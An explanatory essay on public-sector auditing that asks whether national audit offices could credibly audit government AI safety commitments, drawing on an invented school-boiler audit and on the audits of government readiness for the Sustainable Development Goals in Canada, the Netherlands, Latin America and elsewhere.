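# Could national audit offices credibly audit government AI safety commitments?

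## What national audit offices do and what makes an audit credible

A national audit office is the public body that audits a country's government from outside it. Its auditors check whether the government's accounts are right and whether officials spent public money lawfully. In many countries they also check whether public programmes work. Such a body is known internationally as a supreme audit institution (SAI). Nearly all SAIs in United Nations member states belong to the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), which issues the profession's standards, according to the short guide *What are SAIs*. The guide comes from the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), the INTOSAI body that supports audit offices in developing countries.

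National audit offices began by auditing public finances and now also examine some government commitments. According to the UN working paper *The role of external audits in enhancing transparency and accountability* (Guillán Montero and Le Blanc, 2019), by January 2019 more than 70 of them had examined whether their governments were ready to carry out the Sustainable Development Goals, a set of legally non-binding goals that UN members adopted in 2015. Governments now make public commitments about the risks of artificial intelligence too, some about their own use of it and others about how they will oversee the companies that develop it. Whether an audit office could credibly check these commitments depends a good deal on how audit offices work in general.

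### Whom an audit office reports to

In the parliamentary model, used in the United Kingdom and most Commonwealth countries, an independent auditor general heads the audit office and sends its reports to a committee of parliament, often the Public Accounts Committee. The office also answers to parliament for its own conduct. According to OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), it typically submits a report on its own performance and its own accounts, which a private firm usually audits.

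A court of accounts is both an auditor and a judge. Miller writes in *Overview of the different models of SAIs* that about fifty countries have one. Miller is a senior auditor at the French Cour des comptes, the model for many of the others. These courts can hold officials personally liable for mismanaging public money. Most issue dozens of rulings, while Italy's issues hundreds and Brazil's thousands. In most countries they have no jurisdiction over members of the government, so they can sanction the manager who misspent money meant for a commitment, but seldom the minister who made the commitment. French judges can convict only if the offence was fairly grave and did significant financial damage, or if the official gained personally. They presumably could not convict officials who merely neglected a commitment without causing such damage.

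Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Indonesia, among others, use a board whose members decide on audit reports together and send them to parliament, much as an auditor general would. The models can overlap. South Africa and Latvia, which both use the parliamentary model, have recently given their audit offices the power to impose sanctions for the misuse of public money.

An audit office's institutional model affects what happens after a report more than it affects the audit. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) covers all forms of public-sector audit, so auditors in Lisbon, where the office is a court, and in London should do the same job in much the same way.

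### Financial, compliance and performance audits

Take an invented promise: an education ministry undertakes that a qualified engineer will inspect every school boiler by the end of 2025.

Financial auditors would check whether the ministry's accounts of its spending on the school boiler inspections are free of material error or fraud. Compliance auditors would check whether the ministry followed the rules that bind it, such as procurement law when it hired the engineers. Neither group would be able to say whether the boilers had been inspected, because the ministry could record every payment correctly and run a proper tender but inspect only half the schools.

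A performance audit examines that gap. The INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Performance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2026) reproduces INTOSAI's definition of a performance audit as an independent, objective and reliable examination of whether government activities, programmes or organisations operate "in accordance with the principles of economy, efficiency and effectiveness", and whether they could do better. Economy means keeping down the cost of inputs, for example by not overpaying for engineers' time. Efficiency is the relation between inputs and outputs, here the number of sound inspections for the money. Effectiveness means meeting the objective and getting the intended result.

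Effectiveness is the hardest to audit. Auditors can establish whether the inspections took place, but it is harder to establish whether they made schools safer. The best way would be to compare schools that had inspections with similar schools that did not, but the promise covers every school, so there is no such group. Serious boiler accidents are also so rare that a few years without one would prove little. The IDI handbook acknowledges that auditors often have to settle for a more modest objective, such as checking whether the audited body did what it set out to do.

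Performance auditors also take a policy's objective as given and look for shortcomings in how the government pursued it. They do not ask whether boilers were the right priority, or whether the money should have been spent on dealing with asbestos.

In a financial audit, auditors test a statement that the ministry has prepared, whereas in a performance audit they normally measure the activity against the standard themselves. Performance auditors can therefore examine a promise even if the ministry has published nothing about its progress.

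### The boiler audit from question to follow-up

INTOSAI's *The Performance Auditing Process* (2025) divides a performance audit into planning, conducting, reporting and follow-up. In the planning stage, early in 2026, the auditors in the example decide to ask whether the ministry had every school boiler inspected by the end of 2025 and, if not, why not.

Next the auditors need audit criteria, the standards against which they will compare what they find. The promise itself supplies two, "every" and "by the end of 2025". It doesn't define an inspection, so the auditors take a definition from a source the ministry will find hard to dispute, the national safety rules for boilers. In this imaginary country, those rules require an engineer to test the pressure valve and the flue and sign a certificate. INTOSAI allows criteria from laws, standards or good practice, as long as they are relevant,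 complete, neutral and clear to the report's readers. The auditors go through the criteria with the ministry before they start, so that an official who thinks a quick look by the caretaker should count can argue the point before anyone knows the result.

The auditors then check the ministry's register, which lists 12,000 boilers and marks 11,400 of them (95 per cent) as inspected. They pick 300 of those 11,400 entries at random and ask for the certificates. The ministry produces 255 valid ones; for the other 45 it has only an invoice or nothing at all. If the same 85 per cent holds for all 11,400 entries, engineers inspected about 9,700 boilers (between 9,200 and 10,200, allowing for sampling error), or roughly four in five of those on the register. The auditors and an engineer with no ties to the contractors also visit 100 schools. At six of them they find boilers missing from the register,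 so the total of 12,000 is too low.

Evidence of this sort supports what INTOSAI calls reasonable assurance, which is high but never absolute. Auditors who had only read the register and interviewed a few officials could have offered limited assurance at best, a statement that nothing they found gave them reason to doubt the ministry's figures. Both are legitimate, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge how thoroughly the auditors checked the figures.

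The auditors now write up the finding. The standard was that an engineer would properly check every boiler, and the actual figure is about four in five. The cause is that the ministry paid its contractors for each visit and nobody asked to see a certificate. The effect is that the ministry has recorded about 1,700 boilers as inspected with no evidence that an engineer properly checked them. Before publishing, the auditors put the finding to the ministry, which may dispute facts or produce missing papers.

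To address the cause, the auditors recommend that the ministry pay only after receiving a certificate, inspect the unchecked boilers starting with the oldest, and rebuild the register by visiting schools. The ministry accepts the first two recommendations and sets dates for them, but refuses to rebuild the register because of the cost. An auditor general cannot overrule that refusal, though a parliamentary committee can make a senior official defend it in public.

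Two years later the auditors go back and find that the contracts have changed and 1,500 of the 1,700 boilers have certificates, but the register has not improved. They publish these findings too. INTOSAI treats follow-up as part of an audit office's role, and a further report may be needed if the audited body's action is unsatisfactory.

The auditors did this work after the deadline, so it was an implementation audit, which checked whether the ministry did what it promised and what the results were. In 2024 they could instead have done a preparedness audit, checking whether the ministry had a budget, an official in charge, enough engineers and a reliable register. That audit could not have shown whether the ministry kept its promise, but it might have caught the faulty register in time to fix it.

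### Five conditions for a credible audit

An invented example can be as convenient as its inventor likes. The boiler audit comes out well because five premises hold, and for a real promise any of them may fail:

1. The promise yields audit criteria.
2. The office has the mandate to audit the promise, and access to the evidence.
3. The office is independent of those it audits.
4. The office is competent to judge the evidence.
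5. The office's findings have consequences.

The following sections assess whether government AI safety commitments meet each of these conditions, using audits of the Sustainable Development Goals as the closest precedent.

The list draws partly on Guillán Montero and Le Blanc, who judge those earlier audits by relevance, legitimacy and credibility, three criteria that researchers developed for scientific advice to governments. By credibility they mostly mean whether an audit meets professional standards and whether governments and others accept it as sound. Legitimacy concerns the office's right to do the audit, and relevance concerns whether its findings reach the right people in time to matter. The five conditions use "credible" to cover all three, because a technically excellent audit would not be much use to a parliament if the office had no authority to make it or if it came out after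 the decision it bore on.

INTOSAI's auditing standards call for criteria, and for the subject of an audit to be identifiable and open to consistent evaluation. No evidence could show that a ministry had broken a promise such as "The ministry takes boiler safety extremely seriously". Auditors can make a vague promise auditable by borrowing criteria from elsewhere, as they did for the word "inspection". But the more they borrow, the more easily the ministry can object that it never promised to meet those criteria and that the auditors are making policy. Indonesia's audit office faced a similar complaint over the Sustainable Development Goals, when some officials questioned whether it was straying into policy-making.

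Some audit offices have no mandate to conduct performance audits. Even an office with that mandate may lack access to the evidence it needs, for example when a private contractor holds the certificates and the law entitles auditors only to the ministry's papers.

An audit office's independence depends partly on legal safeguards, such as rules on how the auditor general is appointed and who can remove them. It can also erode without anyone breaking a rule. OECD/IDI warn that where ministries neglect their own internal controls, audit offices risk being drawn into work that blurs the line between management and oversight. For example, an office that had helped a ministry design its boiler register would be poorly placed to audit it.

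Few auditors know much about boilers, and the standards do not require them to. INTOSAI lets an office bring in experts if it obtains evidence of their competence, their independence and the quality of their work, but the office alone remains responsible for the report. That evidence is easy to get for boiler engineers, because they hold licences and plenty of them have never worked for the ministry's contractors. It would be much harder to get in a field where nearly everyone who understands the equipment works for its makers. INTOSAI considers audit evidence sufficient if it would persuade a knowledgeable person, whereas the European Court of Auditors' *Audit evidence* refers to a reasonable person. The two would probably agree about boilers, but on a technical question that divides specialists, a reasonable outsider might accept evidence that a knowledgeable one would reject.

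A lack of competence is also harder to spot than a lack of access. Auditors who cannot get the certificates are supposed to say so in the report, which lets readers give its findings less weight, but if auditors misread the certificates, their report will look the same as a good one.

Consequences are the condition with the weakest claim to be on the list, because an audit that everyone ignores may still be accurate and, arguably, credible. The condition is worth keeping because credibility and influence reinforce each other. OECD/IDI find that governments are more likely to act on the findings of offices with a strong reputation, and a reputation rests partly on the impact of past work. Officials who have seen several reports ignored will probably also take less trouble over the next request for documents. Guillán Montero and Le Blanc note that a sound audit can have no effect if it appears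 too early or too late to influence a decision, or if a government finds the criticism unwelcome and plays it down.

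## How audit offices checked readiness for the Sustainable Development Goals

On 25 September 2015 the members of the United Nations adopted the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, a plan for the years 2016 to 2030. It contains 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which range from ending poverty to protecting the oceans, and 169 more specific targets. According to *The Dutch government's preparations aimed at achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2017), a letter from the Netherlands Court of Audit to the Dutch parliament, each government committed to pursuing the goals at home and helping other countries reach them.

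Some of the targets are precise enough for any auditor to check. One calls for fewer than 70 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births worldwide by 2030. Target 2.4 is vaguer, calling on countries to make food production sustainable and farming resilient by the same date. Guillán Montero and Le Blanc describe most of the targets as relatively precise, which fits the maternal mortality target better than target 2.4.

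### A promise without legal force

The 2030 Agenda is a resolution of the UN General Assembly, not a treaty, so a state that falls short of it does not break international law. Guillán Montero and Le Blanc report that accountability was one of the most contentious subjects in the negotiations, partly because of old disputes between richer and poorer countries over sovereignty and aid. The negotiators kept the words "accountability" and "monitoring and evaluation" out of the passages on follow-up, apart from one mention of accountability to citizens. Each government therefore decides how to track its progress, and can present a "voluntary national review" at an annual UN forum in New York.

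Audit offices could still examine the promise, because audit criteria need not be laws. But Guillán Montero and Le Blanc consider an office's jurisdiction stronger where the government had incorporated the goals into its own laws, policies and programmes, since auditors could then hold ministries to a national plan. Elsewhere, auditors had little more than a UN resolution to audit against, and some offices felt they lacked a sound basis for the audit, or even a mandate.

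### Looking before there were results

Audit offices had largely ignored the SDGs' predecessors, the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) of 2000 to 2015. Those goals applied only to developing countries, and governments and donors treated them mostly as a matter of foreign aid. The UN ran the follow-up centrally, and many aid programmes had their own reporting systems. In a 2016 INTOSAI survey, only 17 per cent of 115 offices said they had reviewed or audited the systems and information for reporting progress on the MDGs. That figure also covers other sustainable development issues, and many of the offices that answered yes mentioned the MDGs only as their reason for doing an audit. As an exception, eleven Latin American offices jointly audited their countries' progress towards primary schooling for every child.

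The Netherlands Court of Audit's *A Practical Guide to Government SDG Preparedness Reviews* (2018) draws the lesson from the Millennium Development Goals that a long start-up phase wastes time and puts the results at risk. Auditors who waited until 2031 could establish which targets a government had missed, but it would be too late to do anything about them. The INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Are Nations Prepared for Implementation of the 2030 Agenda?* (2019) gives similar reasons for auditing early. The offices wanted to provide outside oversight of the early work and, while advice could still help, to prod governments that had done nothing.

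An early audit also gives later auditors a baseline. Canada's auditors began planning theirs in January 2017 and soon saw that the federal government had done little about the Agenda. They went ahead anyway, according to *Auditing and implementing the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals* (2019), a guide from INTOSAI's Working Group on Environmental Auditing (WGEA). They thought the audit might make officials more aware of the goals, and that they or their successors could measure progress from it.

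The offices also had their own interests in these audits. INTOSAI had pressed for years for a recognised role in sustainable development, with a strategy that Guillán Montero and Le Blanc call aggressive, and IDI remarks that the audits ensured that the offices themselves were not left behind. Much of the evidence about how the audits went comes from the offices and IDI. Institutions that want a role are apt to find that they performed it well, so it seems wise to allow for some bias in this evidence.

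### Three questions for a whole government

IDI launched its "Auditing SDGs" programme in 2016 with an INTOSAI committee and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). By July 2019 it had supported 73 national offices and one sub-national office in preparedness audits. The offices of Hungary, Myanmar and Kyrgyzstan took the training and then left the programme. Some offices, such as Austria's and Canada's, did audits outside the programme.

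Not all of this work reached the public. UN DESA's *Auditing the preparedness of governments to implement the SDGs* (2025) analysed 62 reports, which it describes as most of those publicly available, but in a 2023 survey 49 per cent of 166 offices, or about 80, said they had done such an audit.

IDI's guidance set three questions:

1. How far has the government adapted the 2030 Agenda to the country's own circumstances?
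2. Has it identified and secured the money and capacities it needs?
3. Has it set up a way to monitor, review and report progress?

The questions come from the UN's guidelines for governments preparing a voluntary national review. The audit guidance groups headings from those guidelines, such as national ownership, institutional framework, means of implementation, and baselines and monitoring, under the three questions. This was a sensible choice, because a government could hardly call a question foreign or unfair when the UN had already suggested that it report on the same subject. But the headings only list topics and set no standard for how good a government's arrangements have to be. On a literal reading, a monitoring committee that meets once a year counts as a way to monitor progress, so the auditors had to find a standard elsewhere.

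Each question contained narrower ones. Under the first, auditors asked whether the government had worked the Agenda into its laws, plans and budget, involved citizens, and divided responsibility among national and local authorities. They also asked whether its economic, social and environmental policies were consistent with one another.

The audits covered the whole of government. A performance auditor normally examines how well a ministry or programme works, but these auditors started from an outcome and traced it to every public body that affected it. For target 2.4, on sustainable food, Latin American auditors looked at government programmes for organic farming and also at tax and insurance policies that discouraged it. An audit of the farming programmes alone could have rated them well and missed the policies working against them.

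Governments had also pledged to "leave no one behind", so the auditors had to check whether official statistics showed how poorer or excluded groups were doing. A national average can improve while conditions for one of these groups get worse.

### From question to finding

Under the guidance, a team first studied the Agenda and decided the audit's scope, including whether to look below the national level. It then drew up an audit design matrix, prepared its tools for collecting and analysing data, and completed an audit plan with deadlines and costs. The matrix is a planning table in which the team enters, for each question, sub-questions that suit the country, the audit criteria, the methods for collecting and analysing data, and the limitations it expects. A team that fills it in honestly will find out before fieldwork if a question has no criterion or if nobody holds the evidence to answer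 it.

Ghana's auditors, who used IDI's guidance, divided the second question into funding and capacity. Under capacity, they checked whether anyone had assessed the needs of the agencies that would carry out the goals. The table below illustrates this with an imaginary country that has 20 ministries.

| Part of the audit | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Has the government identified and secured the money and capacities it needs? |
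| Sub-question | Has each ministry responsible for a goal worked out what staff and skills it lacks? |
| Criterion | National planning rules require every ministry to have an approved plan that states its staffing needs. |
| Evidence | The plans and their approval dates, a questionnaire to all 20 ministries, interviews with planning officials |
| Analysis | Compare the plans with the rules, then trace why any are missing or incomplete. |
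| Limitation | Ministries may overstate their needs, because the plans feed into the budget. |
| Possible finding | Nine ministries have no approved plan because the planning commission sent out its instructions a year late, so the government does not know what capacity it lacks. |

Auditors in Ghana reported that delays in preparing and approving development plans had held back the assessment of what resources and capacities the agencies needed.

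Such a finding is solid, but the auditors in the example have shown only that nine ministries do not know what they lack, not that any of them is short of statisticians. If all 20 plans had been in place, the auditors could have reported that the government met the criterion even if every estimate in the plans was wrong. To catch such errors, they would have had to judge the estimates themselves, which takes knowledge of each ministry's field.

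The audit depends mostly on the criterion. Besides national rules like the one in the example, INTOSAI WGEA lists international agreements, including the Agenda itself, and criteria that auditors develop themselves, for instance by comparing similar activities elsewhere. Auditors have to do more to show that criteria they developed themselves are suitable.

### Evidence and tools

The auditors gathered most of their evidence by reading laws, budgets, internal reports and voluntary national reviews, and by interviewing officials, academics and civil society groups. Many also tried methods that were new to them. Saint Lucia's team ran its first focus group, Uruguay's ran its first survey, and Indonesia's office sent questionnaires to local governments by mobile phone. For the analysis, offices mostly used spreadsheets and other basic software.

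To find out who was in charge, audit teams often drew up a responsibility matrix, usually called a RACI matrix, for "responsible, accountable, consulted, informed". It lists tasks, such as compiling school attendance figures, down the side and public bodies along the top. Each cell shows whether that body does the task, answers for it, gives advice or is only kept informed. Ministries that both answer for the same task may get in each other's way, and a task that no ministry answers for can go undone without anyone noticing.

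Auditors use a related method to find fragmentation, overlap and duplication among government bodies. Fragmentation means several bodies work in the same broad field, overlap means they have similar aims or serve similar people, and duplication means they do the same thing for the same people. Only duplication is plainly wasteful. Child health, for example, needs both a health ministry and a water ministry, so auditors who find fragmentation still have to check whether the bodies coordinate. Spain's auditors found one structure coordinating the SDGs as a whole and another working on Goal 5, gender equality. Brazil's audit office adapted a tool for this kind of analysis and wrote guidance on using it.

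In a gap analysis, auditors compare the systems, money and skills a government has with those it would need. They then use root-cause analysis to find out why the gap exists, as in the boiler example. Auditors need both, because a recommendation that addresses the gap but not its cause will probably have to be repeated. Some teams also analysed budgets, to see whether anyone could track what the government spent on the goals. A gap analysis depends on the auditors' idea of what the government needs, which is bound to be rough for a goal such as ending poverty by 2030.

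### Canada, the Netherlands and Latin America

Canada's audit office did the most thorough check that has been described in detail, and published its report in April 2018. It used a seven-step model that the Netherlands Court of Audit had developed with the European Court of Auditors and that INTOSAI had endorsed. The steps are political commitment, public awareness, clear responsibilities, detailed plans, systems for measuring progress, baselines and reporting.

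Canada's audit office turned the steps into five criteria, which it drew from the government's own commitment, federal laws, and directives on matters such as managing work shared by several departments. One criterion was that Statistics Canada, the national statistics office, had prepared a framework for measuring results on the UN's global indicators. To test this, the auditors checked every data source the statisticians had named. According to INTOSAI WGEA, the criteria allowed the office to give reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance.

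Canada's federal auditors examined seven federal organisations for the period from October 2015 to November 2017 and concluded that the government had made a clear commitment but had no formal approach to carrying it out. They applied this conclusion to the whole federal government because five of the seven were the departments chosen to lead the work. That inference holds up well for coordination, because if the lead departments had no joint plan, the government had none. The audit did not cover the provinces' own preparations, although the provinces run most of Canada's schools and hospitals. According to Guillán Montero and Le Blanc, the audit took six auditors 12 to 18 months.

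The Dutch office applied the same seven steps much more lightly. Between March and June 2017 its staff analysed public sources and interviewed the national coordinator, officials in several ministries, statisticians, and representatives of municipalities, development organisations and companies. They narrowed some of their nine questions considerably to make them answerable. They judged political commitment by whether the government had told parliament in writing that it took responsibility for the goals. For public awareness, they looked at the place of the goals in the school curriculum, mainly through the government's answers to parliamentary questions. In an eleven-page letter, the office praised the swift start and listed points to watch, such as whether light coordination by the minister for foreign trade and development would be enough.

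The office did this work as a review and did not follow INTOSAI's performance audit standards. In its practical guide, the Netherlands Court of Audit says that auditors need a critical and judging attitude, while reviewers need a constructive one and are more likely to offer observations than conclusions. The guide covers reviews by the Dutch office and those of Algeria, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco, the Palestinian Authority and Tunisia. Iraq's office planned a conventional report with full details for the ministries and a letter in a lighter tone for parliament.

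The Dutch office also argues that in most cases it was too early for a conventional audit. Canada is a strong counterexample, since its auditors started planning in the same year, used the same steps and met the standards for a full audit. Unlike the Dutch office, they had national criteria and much more staff time. A review suits an office that has neither, or that mainly wants to encourage a willing government. Its weakness is that a reader cannot easily tell whether a mild letter reflects good preparation or a constructive attitude.

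In Latin America, offices in IDI's programme applied the three questions to a single goal, Goal 5 on gender equality. Chile's office led the 2018 regional audit, which involved 17 offices from Latin America and the Caribbean, one sub-national office and Spain's office. The narrower subject gave auditors things to count. Costa Rica's office, for example, found that only 46 per cent of public bodies had a gender policy.

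Narrowing the subject to Goal 5 did not solve every problem of scope. Governments had money for gender equality, but most had earmarked none of it for Goal 5, so the auditors could not tell whether the 2015 commitment had led to any extra spending. And because governments tended to monitor all the goals through one system, the conclusions about monitoring mostly concerned the whole Agenda.

Eleven Latin American offices, led by Brazil's, had tried another approach in 2017. They graded each government from 0 (no implementation) to 3 (optimised) on 11 aspects of central coordination, such as long-term planning and risk management, and on four aspects of target 2.4. They plotted the averages on a radar chart, which made countries easier to compare than Canada's own criteria would have. But the Latin American criteria came from good-governance frameworks that Brazil's audit office and the Inter-American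 Development Bank had written, so a government with a low grade for risk management could object that it had never promised to do risk management.

### What the offices found difficult

Many offices struggled with the breadth of the subject. At a meeting in New York in July 2017, one participant estimated that the SDGs covered 80 to 90 per cent of government spending, according to the INTOSAI Development Initiative and UN DESA's *SAI Leadership and Stakeholder Meeting* (2017). Participants also wondered how much of a government's education policy was a response to the goals and how much was ordinary policy. Some government departments felt that their regular work should not be audited under an SDG label. The meeting leaned towards including that work because the issues predated the goals. This settled the scope, but it made the audits bigger and left open what governments had changed because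 of their commitment to the goals.

Weak audit criteria were a common complaint. Where national plans ignored the goals or included only some of them, auditors had no domestic standard to compare the facts with.

When auditors assessed whether a government could monitor its progress, a lack of data was itself a finding. Jamaica's office, for example, reported that there were no data for 115 of the indicators, or 47 per cent. For other questions, missing data left auditors without evidence. Missing and unreliable data also made some audits start or finish late, and auditors in India had difficulty combining data from different jurisdictions.

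Most offices in the programme also had trouble getting information that did exist. In Jamaica, one key agency restricted access to its records, kept rescheduling meetings, and let the auditors deal with only one employee, who had little authority. Some governments did not understand why an audit office was interested in the goals, or why it was examining preparations before there were any results.

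Some audit teams also lacked experience. Tuvalu's team had never done a performance audit before. In a 2017 IDI survey, 14 per cent of offices reported difficulty applying the standards for performance audits. Even experienced teams found the whole-of-government approach hard to grasp, because they had always audited one body at a time. According to UN DESA, some offices also lacked the skills to analyse large amounts of data or complicated questions of governance. This may have done limited harm in preparedness audits, where much of the evidence consists of plans, minutes and organisation charts. It would matter more in implementation audits, where auditors have to work with the figures.

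Staff time was short as well. Many teams in IDI's programme had two auditors, who often had other work to do, while Canada's team had six. Botswana's team replaced some of its group interviews with focus groups to save time, and Zambia's team could not reach everyone it wanted to consult. IDI reported that most people involved had underestimated how much work the audits would take.

### Guidance, courses and mentors

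The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI) began its help with the shared guidance, so that each office did not have to invent its own method. IDI's *Finalisation of guidance* (2017) records that a small group, including staff from IDI, UN DESA and the US audit office (the Government Accountability Office), finalised a draft in Washington in January 2017. But IDI was still collecting comments on "version 0" in November 2018, when many offices were well into their audits or had finished them.

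Audit teams then took an eight-week online course on the SDGs, the whole-of-government approach and performance auditing. The first round served 44 offices from five English-speaking regions, and courses for Latin America, French-speaking Africa and the Arab countries were to follow. Mentors and experts advised the teams online and on visits. Experts and auditors from other countries reviewed each audit plan before the fieldwork and each draft report after it, and IDI arranged a further check against INTOSAI's standards. Regional bodies provided additional support. In the Pacific, for instance, offices spent longer on their audit plans, added more review points and received more help on site.

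IDI also required each participating office to put the audit in its annual plan and commit to issuing the report as its national law required. Guillán Montero and Le Blanc explain that the leaders of some offices might otherwise have seen the SDGs as an international distraction and dropped the audit when other work became urgent.

The support suited some of the difficulties better than others, and it suited inexperience well. Georgia's team said that discussions with mentors and experts had helped it with the whole-of-government approach, and the team leader in Tuvalu credited the training with getting a first performance audit done despite a shortage of staff and skills. Most offices told IDI that they valued the mentors highly. Participants gave these views to the organisation that had trained them, but it is plausible that a team of two beginners did better with an experienced auditor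 reading its plan. IDI concluded that the offices had needed still more practical, "how to" guidance.

Training could help much less with missing data, staff shortages or uncooperative agencies. Offices that had trouble getting information approached the audited bodies earlier and more actively, which reduced delays within government. They had less success with organisations outside government, whose records they often had no right to see.

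## What the Sustainable Development Goal audits found and changed

Most of the audits broadly found that the government was committed to the goals and had begun to organise itself, but lacked the data to track them and often did not know what they would cost.

UN staff extracted the main findings and recommendations from 62 published reports and sorted them by theme for UN DESA's *World Public Sector Report 2025* (2025). The table gives the count for each theme and a typical weakness that auditors found.

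| Theme | Count | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, review and reporting | 264 | No baselines or milestones; figures not broken down by social group |
| Resources and budgeting | 179 | No assessment of the money and staff needed |
| Roles, coordination and policy coherence | 171 | Ministries working separately; weak links with local government |
| National planning | 133 | No plan, or a plan that covers only some of the goals |
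| Involving people outside government | 113 | Little part for civil society or companies in planning |
| Communication and awareness | 100 | Local officials and vulnerable groups unaware of the goals |
| Steering bodies | 60 | No committee in charge, or one that had not started work |
| Laws, regulations and policies | 28 | Policies hard to adapt to local conditions |

The counts are probably numbers of separate findings or recommendations. They add up to 1,048, about 17 for each report, so they cannot be numbers of reports. One report with thirty remarks on statistics would therefore add more to the top row than ten reports with two remarks each. The counts do not show how many governments had a given problem, or how serious it was.

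Monitoring comes first among the findings partly because one of the three questions in the audit guidance dealt only with monitoring, and partly because auditors can more easily establish that a statistic is missing than that a minister has the wrong priorities.

Summaries of dozens of audits are also likely to contain some mistakes. UN DESA says Austria's auditors reported that a national steering body was in place, but Guillán Montero and Le Blanc, citing the Austrian office's own summary, list such a body among the auditors' recommendations, so one of the two accounts is presumably wrong.

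Twenty-three offices told IDI that their government had set up a body to coordinate the goals. Ministries had usually made more progress working with one another than with regional and local authorities. In most countries nobody had assessed what resources the goals would need. The availability of data varied a good deal. Malaysia's government had figures for 45 per cent of 244 indicators. In a country that IDI does not name, 47 of 230 indicators were ready to use, officials could calculate another 106 from existing sources, and 77 had no data. In one country the task force responsible for monitoring had never met.

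### Georgia, Jamaica and Spain

Georgia's government had drawn up a matrix listing the national targets and indicators for each goal, the body responsible for each target, a baseline and a source of data. This was more than many governments had. But Georgia's auditors found that the duties of the public bodies were still unclear and that nobody had decided who should produce the data for 32 of the global indicators. Government agencies still worked separately and gave little thought to how progress on one goal might help or hinder another. Municipalities had no development plans, so the goals had not reached local government.

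Jamaica's government had created an oversight committee that included ministries, companies, academics and civil society groups. The country's auditors found that responsibilities were unclear, which made it harder for public bodies to work the goals into their own plans. They also found that no law or policy required public bodies to follow common statistical standards or coordinate with the national statistics office, which was a likely cause of the country's missing data.

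Spain's auditors looked only at gender equality. They found that the government had set aside money for a pact against gender violence, but that its action plan for the 2030 Agenda contained no budget estimates. The indicators were adequate nationally but unavailable for regions and municipalities. The auditors suggested changing the membership of the High-Level Group, Spain's top coordinating body for the goals, because its member ministries, including the one responsible for gender equality, were not represented at a comparable level.

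The auditors needed little specialist knowledge of statistics or gender policy to find these gaps, and auditors could look for similar ones in a government's arrangements for AI.

### The same advice almost everywhere

UN DESA describes the recommendations in the 62 reports as almost identical in rich and poor countries. Guillán Montero and Le Blanc noticed the same about the findings in 2019. They remark that development practitioners would recognize the list of weaknesses, and that a decade earlier it would have seemed like a common-sense account of what was going wrong with the Millennium Development Goals.

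Governments may share these weaknesses. In that case, as Guillán Montero and Le Blanc suggest, the agreement between offices makes each audit more credible. But most of the offices had also taken the same course, asked the same questions and had their drafts reviewed by the same organisation, so they were bound to write under similar headings. Canada's and Austria's offices worked outside the programme and still found similar problems. That is some evidence that governments share the weaknesses, but not much, because the Canadian model covered much the same ground as IDI's questions. Shared weaknesses and shared methods probably both contributed to the similar findings.

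The similarity of the recommendations also matters for judging the audits' influence, because advice that suits every government tends to require little change from any of them. A ministry can agree to strengthen coordination without giving anything up, and it would look odd if it refused. Costa Rica's audit office made a recommendation that anyone could check later, that every public institution should have a gender policy and carry it out.

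### What acceptance meant

Around 65 per cent of offices told IDI in 2019 that their government had accepted their recommendations. IDI does not state how many offices the percentage covers, but it thanks 41 national offices for contributing to its publication. If the percentage refers to those 41, about 27 governments had accepted the recommendations, a little over a third of the 73 countries in the programme.

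The other governments had not necessarily refused. Some audit offices had yet to publish their reports, and IDI expected the number to rise. Colombia's and Poland's offices have no mandate to make recommendations. In eleven countries, the audited bodies had accepted every recommendation, including in Ghana, Chile, Georgia and Spain.

The head of India's audit office, who chaired the INTOSAI committee that helped run the programme, writes in a foreword to the publication that governments had accepted most of the constructive recommendations and acted on them. IDI gives a figure for acceptance but none for action. An audit needs consequences to be credible, and a letter accepting its recommendations is weak evidence that it had any.

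Someone also has to check later whether the government did what it promised, and often nobody does. Guillán Montero and Le Blanc cite a survey in which only 44 per cent of countries had an audit office or legislature that reported publicly in 2015 on how the government had carried out audit recommendations. In another survey, only 66 of 100 parliaments had procedures for reviewing audit reports. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2019) reports that some audit offices at a UN workshop in July 2019 worried that nobody followed up their recommendations and that they had no recourse when this happened.

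### Changes that followed the audits

The most convincing cases are those in which officials changed the specific thing auditors had raised. The Brazilian government's draft bill to create a national commission for the goals left out regional and local representatives. After the audit office asked about this, the government amended the bill to include them.

In Georgia, officials considerably improved the national matrix during the audit after queries from the auditors, but the final report still listed 32 indicators with no body responsible for the data. Spain's government changed the membership of the High-Level Group, as its auditors had recommended. In response to a recommendation, Canada's government set up new structures to coordinate the goals.

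Elsewhere, the evidence that the audits led to change is little more than timing. Bosnia and Herzegovina's Council of Ministers adopted a framework for implementing the goals in 2021, after the audit, and public institutions then worked it into their strategies, according to UN DESA's survey of audit offices. The audit may well have prompted the framework, but by then the 2030 Agenda was six years old and the government had other reasons to want one. Brazil's government produced a development strategy for 2020 to 2031, and UN DESA says only that it "seemed to be based on" the audit office's recommendations. Botswana's government launched a roadmap for the goals in February 2018, while auditors were examining its preparations. IDI lists the roadmap as government action inspired by the audits, but UN DESA says only that the two coincided.

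The Dutch government did not respond to its audit office's letter of September 2017. Sixteen months later, the only effect Guillán Montero and Le Blanc could report was that the letter had strengthened the office's work with parliament on the goals. The case is a warning that a government may not answer its auditors, though it may not be typical. The office had done a light review and listed points to watch, which gave ministers little to accept or reject, and its praise for their swift start may have made the letter easier to set aside. Canada's government did respond to a full audit with a plainly critical conclusion, but two cases are too few to show whether the difference in method was the reason.

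### Saint Lucia, 2018 to 2021

The Caribbean island state of Saint Lucia is a rare case where an audit can be compared with what the government did about it. Its audit office examined the government's preparedness in 2018, with support from IDI, and did a follow-up audit in 2021. UN DESA's account is based on an interview with the office.

By 2021 the government had fully implemented some of the recommendations. It had carried out a rapid assessment, with help from the United Nations, to produce a plan for the goals. It had also changed the membership of the committee that coordinates them, which had begun to meet every quarter with updates from all ministries. The committee used the audit report as a reference for judging progress and invited the auditors to its meetings.

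The government had taken no action on three other recommendations. Public bodies still worked on the goals separately, and the budget, policies and programmes were not in line with the goals. The auditors issued three new recommendations, calling for more collaboration and for commitment from the highest political level.

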